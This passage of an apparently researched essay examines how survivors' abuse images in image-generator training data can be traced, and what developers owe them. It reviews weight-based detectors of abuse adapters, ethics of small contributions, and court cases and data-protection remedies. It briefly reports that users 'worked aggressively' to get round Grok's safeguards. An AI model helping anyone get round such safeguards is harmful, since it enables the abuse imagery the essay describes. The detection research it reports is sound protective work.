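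Investigators have a far better chance of proving a connection when the pictures were used to train an adapter. If the police find the adapter on a suspect's computer next to the folder of pictures, those files may establish that the pictures were used. Some adapters also contain a record of how they were trained. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 adapters from a large hosting platform. Only 21% came from software that stores details such as image-dataset information, caption frequencies and trigger words. Another 45% recorded little more than the original model, the length of training and a trigger word. The uploader can also falsify these details.

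The pictures' influence is also easier to test, because the original model serves as a comparison. An investigator can generate a picture from the same noise with and without the adapter, and any difference must come from the adapter. If the adapter was trained only on one person's pictures, this is close to a direct test of their combined influence. Anybody can do this for ordinary portraits, but only an authorised body could do it for abuse imagery.

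Even without the folder, membership tests do much better on adapted models. *CGI-DM* (2024) reports about 90% accuracy in recognising the pictures used to adapt several versions of Stable Diffusion. That is strong support for other evidence, but a court would need to know how often the method mistakes an unused picture of the same person for one that was used.

### Examining adapters without generating pictures

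Africa and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, looked for a way to recognise harmful adapters from the weights alone. Their method starts from a simplified picture of what an adapter does to an input *x*:

Δ*W* · *x* = γ · (*a*ᵀ*x*) · *w*

The list *a* determines which inputs trigger the change, *w* is what the adapter adds, and γ is its strength. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, recovers the direction of *w* regardless of γ. The researchers did this for several layers, joined the results into one list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on it.

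The researchers worked only with harmless adapters, using the apparent age of synthetic faces as a stand-in. On 300 adapters trained on faces of children, youths or adults, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen adapter from the right category scores higher than one from another category, so 0.5 would be chance. On 957 adapters in seven categories, including faces, birds and textures, it reached 0.976. When the researchers applied the age classifier to 627 adapters unrelated to people, it did not confidently assign any of them to an age group.

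The classifier still recovered some information when the team concealed what an adapter had learned, though the AUROC for age fell to 0.83. The team did not test adapters trained on abuse imagery, and its adapters were simpler than those in circulation because each had only one subject.

Suriyakumar and colleagues, some of whom work at Thorn, tested real abuse adapters held by authorised organisations. Their software feeds random noise into the adapted model and records its internal activity without producing a picture. It recognised all 18 abuse adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev. Because these samples are small, the true miss rate could still be as high as 15% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4% for FLUX.1-dev, at 95% confidence.

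For FLUX, the software also wrongly flagged 4.21% of the harmless adapters. At that rate, a platform that checked 100,000 harmless adapters would get about 4,200 false alarms. The software also flagged some adult adapters, but the researchers point out that the makers of those adapters may really have used abuse images.

Both methods identify a category of content, not a person. The British study could not have identified a person because it used synthetic faces labelled by age group. A positive result could justify removing an adapter or passing it to the police, but a survivor could not learn from it whether their pictures were used to train the adapter. To identify a person, researchers would have to show that an adapter resembles others trained on pictures of that person more than it resembles adapters trained on pictures of similar-looking people. Neither study tried this.

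### A survivor's picture and a resemblance

Suppose C3P confirms that a survivor's picture matches an entry in LAION-5B. An investigator later finds a generated picture of a child who looks somewhat like the survivor and traces it to a particular model.

The first claim, that the dataset listed the picture, is established because an analyst has reviewed the picture and its hash matches the one LAION recorded in early 2023.

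The developer of an early Stable Diffusion model probably trained on the picture if its entry was in the English part of the dataset, though the link may have failed on the day of the download. If the developer used Re-LAION-5B, the entry had already been removed. If the developer has not disclosed its training data, the match provides no information about the model. The developer's download records could show whether it obtained the picture. With access to the weights, C3P could also run a membership test on the picture without generating anything, but a positive result would add little evidence unless the picture appeared many times in the training data.

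To show that the model can reproduce the picture, an authorised analyst would have to compare the output with the picture and find details that are unlikely to match by chance, such as the same room, clothing and camera angle. Without such details, "some resemblance" does not make the output a near copy.

The resemblance is even weaker evidence of influence. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that models with no training photographs in common can produce nearly identical faces. Chance matches also become more likely as people look at more outputs. If one unrelated face in 10,000 looked this much like the survivor, someone who looked at 1,000 generated faces would have a 9.5% chance of finding at least one such match.

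Even if an analyst who knows the case is certain that the picture shows the survivor, the original training data is only one possible source of the likeness. Somebody may have given the software a photograph to alter, or adapted the model using the survivor's pictures. The investigator should therefore look for an adapter and the files used to make it before trying to trace the likeness to one of 5.85 billion entries.

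## What is owed to the people pictured, and does it depend on proof of influence?

Survivors of recorded abuse have said a lot publicly about their pictures, mostly about the people who keep copying and viewing them. C3P and NCMEC brought together the Phoenix 11, eleven women who each survived abuse that was photographed or filmed. In *DON’T LEAVE CSAM VICTIMS BEHIND IN LEGISLATIVE EFFORTS*, the Phoenix 11 told ministers from five countries that people were still distributing these recordings. Another survivor complained of having to spend more than two hours a day searching for the pictures so that companies would take them down. "This shouldn't be our job," the survivor says in C3P's *New report shares survivor experiences with tech companies’ failures*.

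A survivor writing for openDemocracy describes losing control of their name as well as their pictures. Uploaders attach the name to videos of other people's abuse, and those videos can appear when an employer or relative searches for it.

Generative AI has given offenders a further use for old recordings. They collect pictures of particular victims, including a survivor whom the IWF's *The horror and the heartbreak* calls Olivia, and now use the collections to train adapters that place the victim in new scenes. In its 2026 report, the IWF says that training on abuse imagery directly re-victimises survivors. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) applies the same idea to general models, describing the links found in LAION-5B as evidence of harm and revictimisation in the tools themselves.

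The Stanford audit alone cannot establish that the people pictured are owed something even without proof of influence on a model's outputs, because it measured whether pictures were listed in the dataset, not what effect they had. That conclusion also requires the moral premise that copying such a picture into a training set wrongs the person in it, whatever the model learns.

### If only effects count

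If a developer wrongs people only by making someone worse off, then it did no wrong by training on a picture that left the model unchanged. Among 5.85 billion entries, most single pictures probably changed the model very little. Where a dataset holds several copies of a picture, removing one may change nothing.

Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether this kind of reasoning excuses anybody. In a 1975 paper, Jonathan Glover imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people are each eating 100 beans. Each bandit plainly does harm if he takes one person's whole lunch. If each instead takes one bean from every plate, the villagers still go hungry, even though no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. In a harsher version from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a thousand torturers each increase the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too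 small to feel. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if nobody would notice its effect alone.

A developer is in a simpler position than the bandits, because one developer copies the whole set. Each of Parfit's torturers originally pressed a button a thousand times on a single victim, and nobody would excuse such a torturer because no single press made a perceptible difference. The developer likewise has to answer for the combined effect of all the abuse images. The small effect of any one image is relevant only to the question of what is owed to one survivor.

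Shelly Kagan proposed in 2011 that people in such cases should look at the expected effect. If a shop reorders chickens only in batches of 25, most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken. The same reasoning can make a single picture matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use a model to produce 10 million abuse images, and that 1% of these would not exist if the developer had removed LAION's 2,236 matched links. Then

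10,000,000 × 0.01 / 2,236 ≈ 45

abuse images for each link, on average.

Mark Budolfson objected in 2019 that the average can be far above the expected effect of one more purchase, because real supply chains have slack. Training data also has slack, because it contains duplicates and similar pictures. The 1% is also a guess, and the true figure could be zero. So if only effects count, nobody yet knows whether developers owe survivors anything for training on their pictures.

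### Copying a record of abuse

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein described an intruder who enters a house while the owner is out, naps in the owner's bed on sheets the intruder brought, and leaves no trace. The owner loses nothing and never finds out. Most people still think the intruder wronged the owner, because the house was not the intruder's to use. A developer who downloads an abuse image, trains on it and deletes it has also used something nobody was entitled to use, no matter how many other pictures were in the download.

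Criminal law takes this line on possession. A prosecutor does not have to prove that a collector's private copy made the child's life worse.

One reasonable objection is that nobody looked at the images during training. Survivors suffer from knowing that strangers watch their abuse, and software that converts pictures into numbers does not watch them. Training without viewing is therefore less grave, but somebody still copied the record of the abuse and built a product with it. The other objection is that no developer who used LAION-5B in 2022 meant to collect abuse images. Ignorance reduces their blame, but they may still owe something to the people pictured, just as a person who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle still has to give it back.

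This argument explains why developers must delete the pictures but helps little in setting a sum of money. It also needs an exception for organizations such as NCMEC, which hold abuse images to identify victims and stop the images from circulating.

### Consent and control

A third approach starts from a person's control over their own image. It covers people the argument about abuse records leaves out, such as an adult whose former partner posted an intimate picture of them. That person can object to the picture's use in training without showing that it affected the model, just as they could object to a stranger hanging it on a wall.

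Developers could not ask everybody in billions of pictures for consent, and few people would want a veto over every street scene in which they appear. Since 1907, German law has generally required consent to publish someone's portrait, but not if the person merely appears in the background of a landscape or as part of a gathering. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity gives a more general test of whether information moves in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. Relatives looking at a birthday photograph on a family blog fits that setting, but training a commercial image generator on it probably does not, even though the blog was public.

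Training on an abuse image is much worse than training on that birthday photograph, and the difference must come from what the picture records and how much it exposes. Lack of consent alone doesn't explain it, since nobody agreed to either use.

### Complicity and benefit

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discussed the bombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that no single crew affected the outcome. Kutz still held the crews accountable because they intentionally took part in a collective act. His argument clearly applies to an offender who trains an adapter on Olivia's pictures. It hardly applies to a developer whose software collected abuse images among billions of other files, because the developer was not trying to take part in the trade. A hosting site that keeps distributing the model after the images are discovered is somewhere in between.

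Daniel Butt argued in 2007 that people who benefit from an injustice they did not commit may owe something to its victims. If a few thousand abuse images made a model no more useful, its developer has no benefit to give up, so this argument depends partly on whether the images influenced the model.

Developers did gain whatever money they saved by not having a child-safety body screen the data, and an accountant could estimate that sum without any attribution research.

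### Training a detector on abuse images

Developers train classifiers on confirmed abuse images to detect new abuse material, so they are using survivors' pictures again, this time to protect other children. The case for this is strong if only effects count, but if what matters is survivors' control over their pictures, they should have a say even when the purpose is good.

The Phoenix 11 have strongly supported detection. They objected when the European Union considered a privacy rule they understood would stop platforms from scanning with tools like PhotoDNA. In their statement on Apple's scanning plan, they complained that the debate left out survivors. *WE ARE THOSE CHILDREN*, also by the Phoenix 11, makes the same complaint about academics who criticised an EU proposal. But their support for scanning for known images does not mean they agree to have their own pictures used as training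 examples, and eleven women cannot consent for thousands of others.

If one picture among many thousands hardly changes a detector, the agency that trains it can leave out the pictures of survivors who refuse without weakening it, unless a large share of survivors refuse. The agency cannot ask victims whom nobody has identified. For their pictures, a panel of survivors could set the terms, such as who holds the files, what else the model may be used for, and when the files must be destroyed.

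The NudeNet dataset included pictures of identified victims and met no such terms. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection wants anyone who distributes a dataset or model to give users a way to report such material.

Some detectors can be trained partly without abuse images. In 2022, researchers at Monash University and the Australian Federal Police began asking adults to donate ordinary photographs of themselves as children, with informed consent, for this kind of research. Software can be trained on these pictures to recognise children but not abuse, so they do not remove the dilemma entirely.

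Medicine has a precedent. Eduard Pernkopf, a Viennese anatomist and Nazi, produced an anatomical atlas with drawings partly based on the bodies of people the regime had executed. Some surgeons still find it better than any other. In 2017, Rabbi Joseph Polak wrote an opinion permitting its use to help patients, as long as its origin was disclosed. A developer of detectors could follow the same rule by disclosing that the tool was trained on pictures of real victims.

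### Family photographs

*Generative AI*, a report on online child sexual exploitation, counts children whose innocuous pictures were used to train models among the victims. By that definition, the children who appear in hundreds of millions of LAION-5B's pictures would probably count as victims, regardless of how anyone later used the model. Such a broad definition weakens the word "victim". The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says more narrowly that abusive imagery often draws on real children's faces or bodies, sometimes only through training data.

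Together, these family photographs probably contributed far more to early generators' ability to depict children than a few thousand abuse images did. If influence alone determined what developers owe, they would owe more to the families as a group than to the survivors. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that how a picture was made matters at least as much as what a model learned from it.

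Families can still have a legitimate complaint. Hye Jung Han, who wrote the Human Rights Watch report on Brazil, told Fortune (2024) that Brazilian law prohibits processing children's personal data without a guardian's consent. Parents who object did nothing wrong by posting the picture, and they should be able to have it removed without showing that it influenced any output.

### Restitution when thousands hold the same picture

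US courts dealt with tiny contributions to a harm long before image generators existed. Doyle Paroline admitted possessing between 150 and 300 abuse images, two of which showed a woman known in court as Amy. Thousands of others had her pictures too. Amy asked Paroline for nearly $3.4 million for her lost income and future treatment.

The victim's losses would have been about the same if Paroline had never existed, so an ordinary test of causation would have given her nothing from him or from any other single possessor. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected that result, but it also refused to make Paroline pay the whole amount. It required some causal connection and told courts to set a sum that reflects the defendant's "relative role" in causing the losses. Courts should consider, among other things, how many images the defendant had, whether he distributed them,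 and how many other offenders were likely to be caught.

If possessors split the amount equally, each would owe Amy about $3,400 if there were 1,000 of them and $68 if there were 50,000. Congress responded to this difficulty in 2018 by setting a minimum of $3,000 per offender for each victim. It also created a fund, financed by offenders, from which a victim can instead take a single payment of $35,000, adjusted for inflation.

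The ruling fits Parfit's conclusion well, since it treats each possessor as responsible for a share of a joint harm. It doesn't directly help a survivor against an AI company, because restitution follows a criminal conviction, and possession is a crime only if the possessor knows what the files are.

The civil route, often called Masha's Law, requires less proof. Anyone who was a victim of certain federal offences as a child and suffered personal injury as a result can claim either actual losses or a fixed $150,000. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a federal appeals court applied the law to a lawyer who had turned stock photographs of two girls into pornographic exhibits for use in court. It upheld an award of $300,000 for the two girls without requiring them to prove their actual losses.

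### Real and invented children

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows states to ban child pornography because producing it involves abusing a child, and because the pictures are a lasting record that does further harm as they circulate. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on realistic sexual images of children who did not exist. The Court said such an image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production", and called the link to later abuse "contingent and indirect".

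Neither ruling considered a generator trained on real abuse images. Pfefferkorn's argument that such training can remove constitutional protection has some support in *Ferber*, because the developer copied the lasting record that worried the Court. But the generated image may not be connected to that record. If a few hundred abuse images among billions of files had no effect on the generated image, a defendant can fairly argue that the link is even weaker than the one the Court rejected in *Ashcroft*.

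Pfefferkorn's rule could also make one image legal and another illegal even though they look the same, because different models produced them. The law already treats a photograph of a 17-year-old differently from one of a young-looking adult because of how they were made, even when the two are indistinguishable.

What is owed to survivors often doesn't depend on proof that training data influenced an output. The *Ashcroft* ruling left in place a separate ban on images altered to show an identifiable child, and appeals courts have since upheld convictions under it. If people can recognise a survivor in a generated image, it makes no difference whether the likeness came from training data, an adapter or an uploaded photograph.

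### Does a model contain what it has memorized?

Copyright courts have come closest to ruling on what a model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in answer to simple requests. The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November 2025 that the lyrics were fixed in the model and that this legally counted as a copy (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). It inferred memorization by comparing the outputs with the originals, without seeing OpenAI's training data. The court held that an exception for text and data mining covered assembling the dataset but not memorization during training.

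OpenAI appealed in early December, according to MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher court. The Munich court went further in a 2026 case against the music generator Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared memorization to the compression in JPEG and MP3 files, which discard detail but still count as copies.

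London's High Court had reached a different result on 4 November 2025, in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Judge Joanna Smith found that Stable Diffusion "does not store any of those Copyright Works", as quoted by IRIS, the legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The two courts had different claims before them, although The Freelance describes the rulings as directly contradictory. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty never alleged that the model stored copies. Getty argued instead that the model was an infringing copy because making it in Britain would have been an infringement.

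The judge described the weights as purely the product of learned patterns. That is too broad for Stable Diffusion in general, since Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred training pictures from an early version, but it may still be right about Getty's pictures. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), calling the point novel and important. Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

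The EU's highest court may settle the matter for EU member states in a Hungarian case against Google. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that the court's adviser has suggested Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, but the judges do not have to follow that advice.

These rulings give survivors a legal argument but no remedy, because copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the person who took it, who in abuse imagery is often the abuser. The argument is that if a model contains a copy of a song it can reproduce, it may also contain a copy of an abuse image it can reproduce. US law counts stored data as a visual depiction if it "is capable of conversion into a visual image". Under the Munich ruling's reasoning, a model's weights would meet this definition for any abuse image the model had memorized. Someone would first have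 to show that the model had memorized such an image, so this route depends on evidence from the model.

### Survivors against AI companies

Most of the recent lawsuits avoid claims about training. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that five plaintiffs are suing xAI and Stability AI, alleging that people they knew used the companies' tools to turn ordinary photographs into abuse images. In one case, a stepfather allegedly made about 7,000 images and videos from a single photograph. That photograph's influence on the output is obvious because the user supplied it. The plaintiffs want money and better safeguards. Stability AI replied that it has "robust safeguards" and takes its ethical responsibilities seriously.

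Oregon and Virginia sued over Grok on 23 November 2026. Oregon's case rests on consumer law and accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety, according to Silverman (2026), *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. A spokesperson for SpaceX's AI business said users had worked aggressively to get round its safeguards and that it had since tightened them.

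The California suit of 26 August is different because the plaintiff, Jane Doe, alleges that xAI trained Grok on recordings of her own abuse. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train* reports that the suit relies on Masha's Law. The article attributes the suit to "thousands of real victims", but this is the possible size of the class, not the number of people who have sued. Doe also asks the court to order xAI to destroy the abuse material it allegedly generated, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*.

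According to Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, her lawyers say C3P used fingerprints of the known series to identify AI-generated images of her on X. A match suggests that software altered one of the known pictures or closely reproduced it, because an entirely new scene would not match. The match is therefore good evidence that the images depict Doe, but weak evidence about xAI's training data, because a user may have uploaded the picture. Her lawyers also point out in the complaint that Grok's terms treat posts on X as training material, but permission to use posts does not show that xAI used a particular file.

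Doe may not need the training claim. Her lawyer Margaret Mabie said the known series makes it possible to prove that the child is real, living and identifiable, which defendants in AI cases can usually dispute.

### Erasure under data-protection law

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased if, for example, an organisation processed it unlawfully. A recognisable photograph can be personal data. The right doesn't depend on whether the data affected anything. An organisation may refuse if erasure would seriously impair scientific research, but this reason is weaker the less a picture matters to the dataset, and a dataset publisher could hardly claim it for one picture among billions.

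Erasure from a model is harder to obtain. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. Regulators can order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or, if necessary, the whole model. The person pictured may therefore need some evidence that the model memorized their data, but not that the data influenced a particular output.

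To get compensation under the GDPR, a person must show that a breach of the regulation caused them damage. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that the damage need not meet a minimum level of seriousness, so distress can be enough. A survivor could claim for the distress of learning that a company had copied a picture of them, without arguing that the picture changed what the model generates.

### What each remedy can do

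| Remedy | What the person usually has to show | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A confirmed match with a dataset entry | Everything, until somebody acts on it |
| Deletion from the dataset | A confirmed match or a valid objection | Earlier copies and trained models |
| Withdrawal of the model | Unlawful training data or a harmful ability | Copies that users have downloaded |
| Compensation | An injury and some causal link | The picture and the model, unless a court also orders their removal |

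Deletion is the easiest remedy to provide and should not depend on proof of influence. Survivors should not have to request it, since an authorised body can find their pictures by hash. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, but it covers content that users publish, not files in a company's training set.

There is a precedent for withdrawing models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the developer of the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with users' photographs, after accusing the company of misleading users about face recognition. The FTC did not have to show which photographs had improved the models. Withdrawing every generator that trained on someone's holiday picture would be disproportionate. Withdrawal is much easier to justify for a model that trained on abuse images and can also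 produce them, and the stronger reason is that it can produce them. In other cases a developer can use clean data for the next version and retire the old one, as Stability AI has done with the models in the Getty case.

A fixed payment to each survivor with a confirmed match would avoid most disputes over causation. Companies that trained on unscreened data could fund the payments in proportion to what they saved by not screening. The US fund for victims already pays without tracing each loss to an offender. A fixed sum would be too little for some survivors, so it should not prevent them from suing for more.

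### Can telling a survivor do harm?

Amy's case suggests that learning that one's pictures are being traded can itself be part of the injury. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, her therapist had described her as "back to normal" when her early treatment ended. She got worse as a teenager, and learning at 17 that people were trading her pictures online was a major blow to her recovery.

Survivors who don't know that their pictures were found in a training set cannot ask for erasure, join a lawsuit or claim from a fund. Someone who considered only effects might still not tell them, particularly if the pictures had already been deleted, but an official who makes that decision for survivors repeats, in a small way, their original loss of control.

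It is better to ask survivors in advance whether they want to be notified. The FBI runs a programme that notifies identified victims when their pictures turn up in investigations, and victims can choose whether to hear from it. Jane Doe still receives its updates, CyberScoop reports. Survivors could have a similar choice about datasets and models. They could also choose to have notices sent to a lawyer or support worker, who would act on them and tell the survivor only what they want to know. A letter to a home address could reveal the abuse to relatives who never knew about it.

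C3P did not say how many of the pictures found through LAION-5B showed Canadian victims, according to CKPG Today's *‘Slap in the face’*. A general announcement like that leaves every survivor wondering whether their picture was among them. An individual notice should be sent only after an analyst has confirmed the match. It should state which dataset listed the picture, whether the file is gone, what the survivor can claim, and that nobody can tell what a model learned from the picture. NCMEC already offers crisis support and puts families in touch with others who have had similar experiences, so the notice could include an offer of that help.
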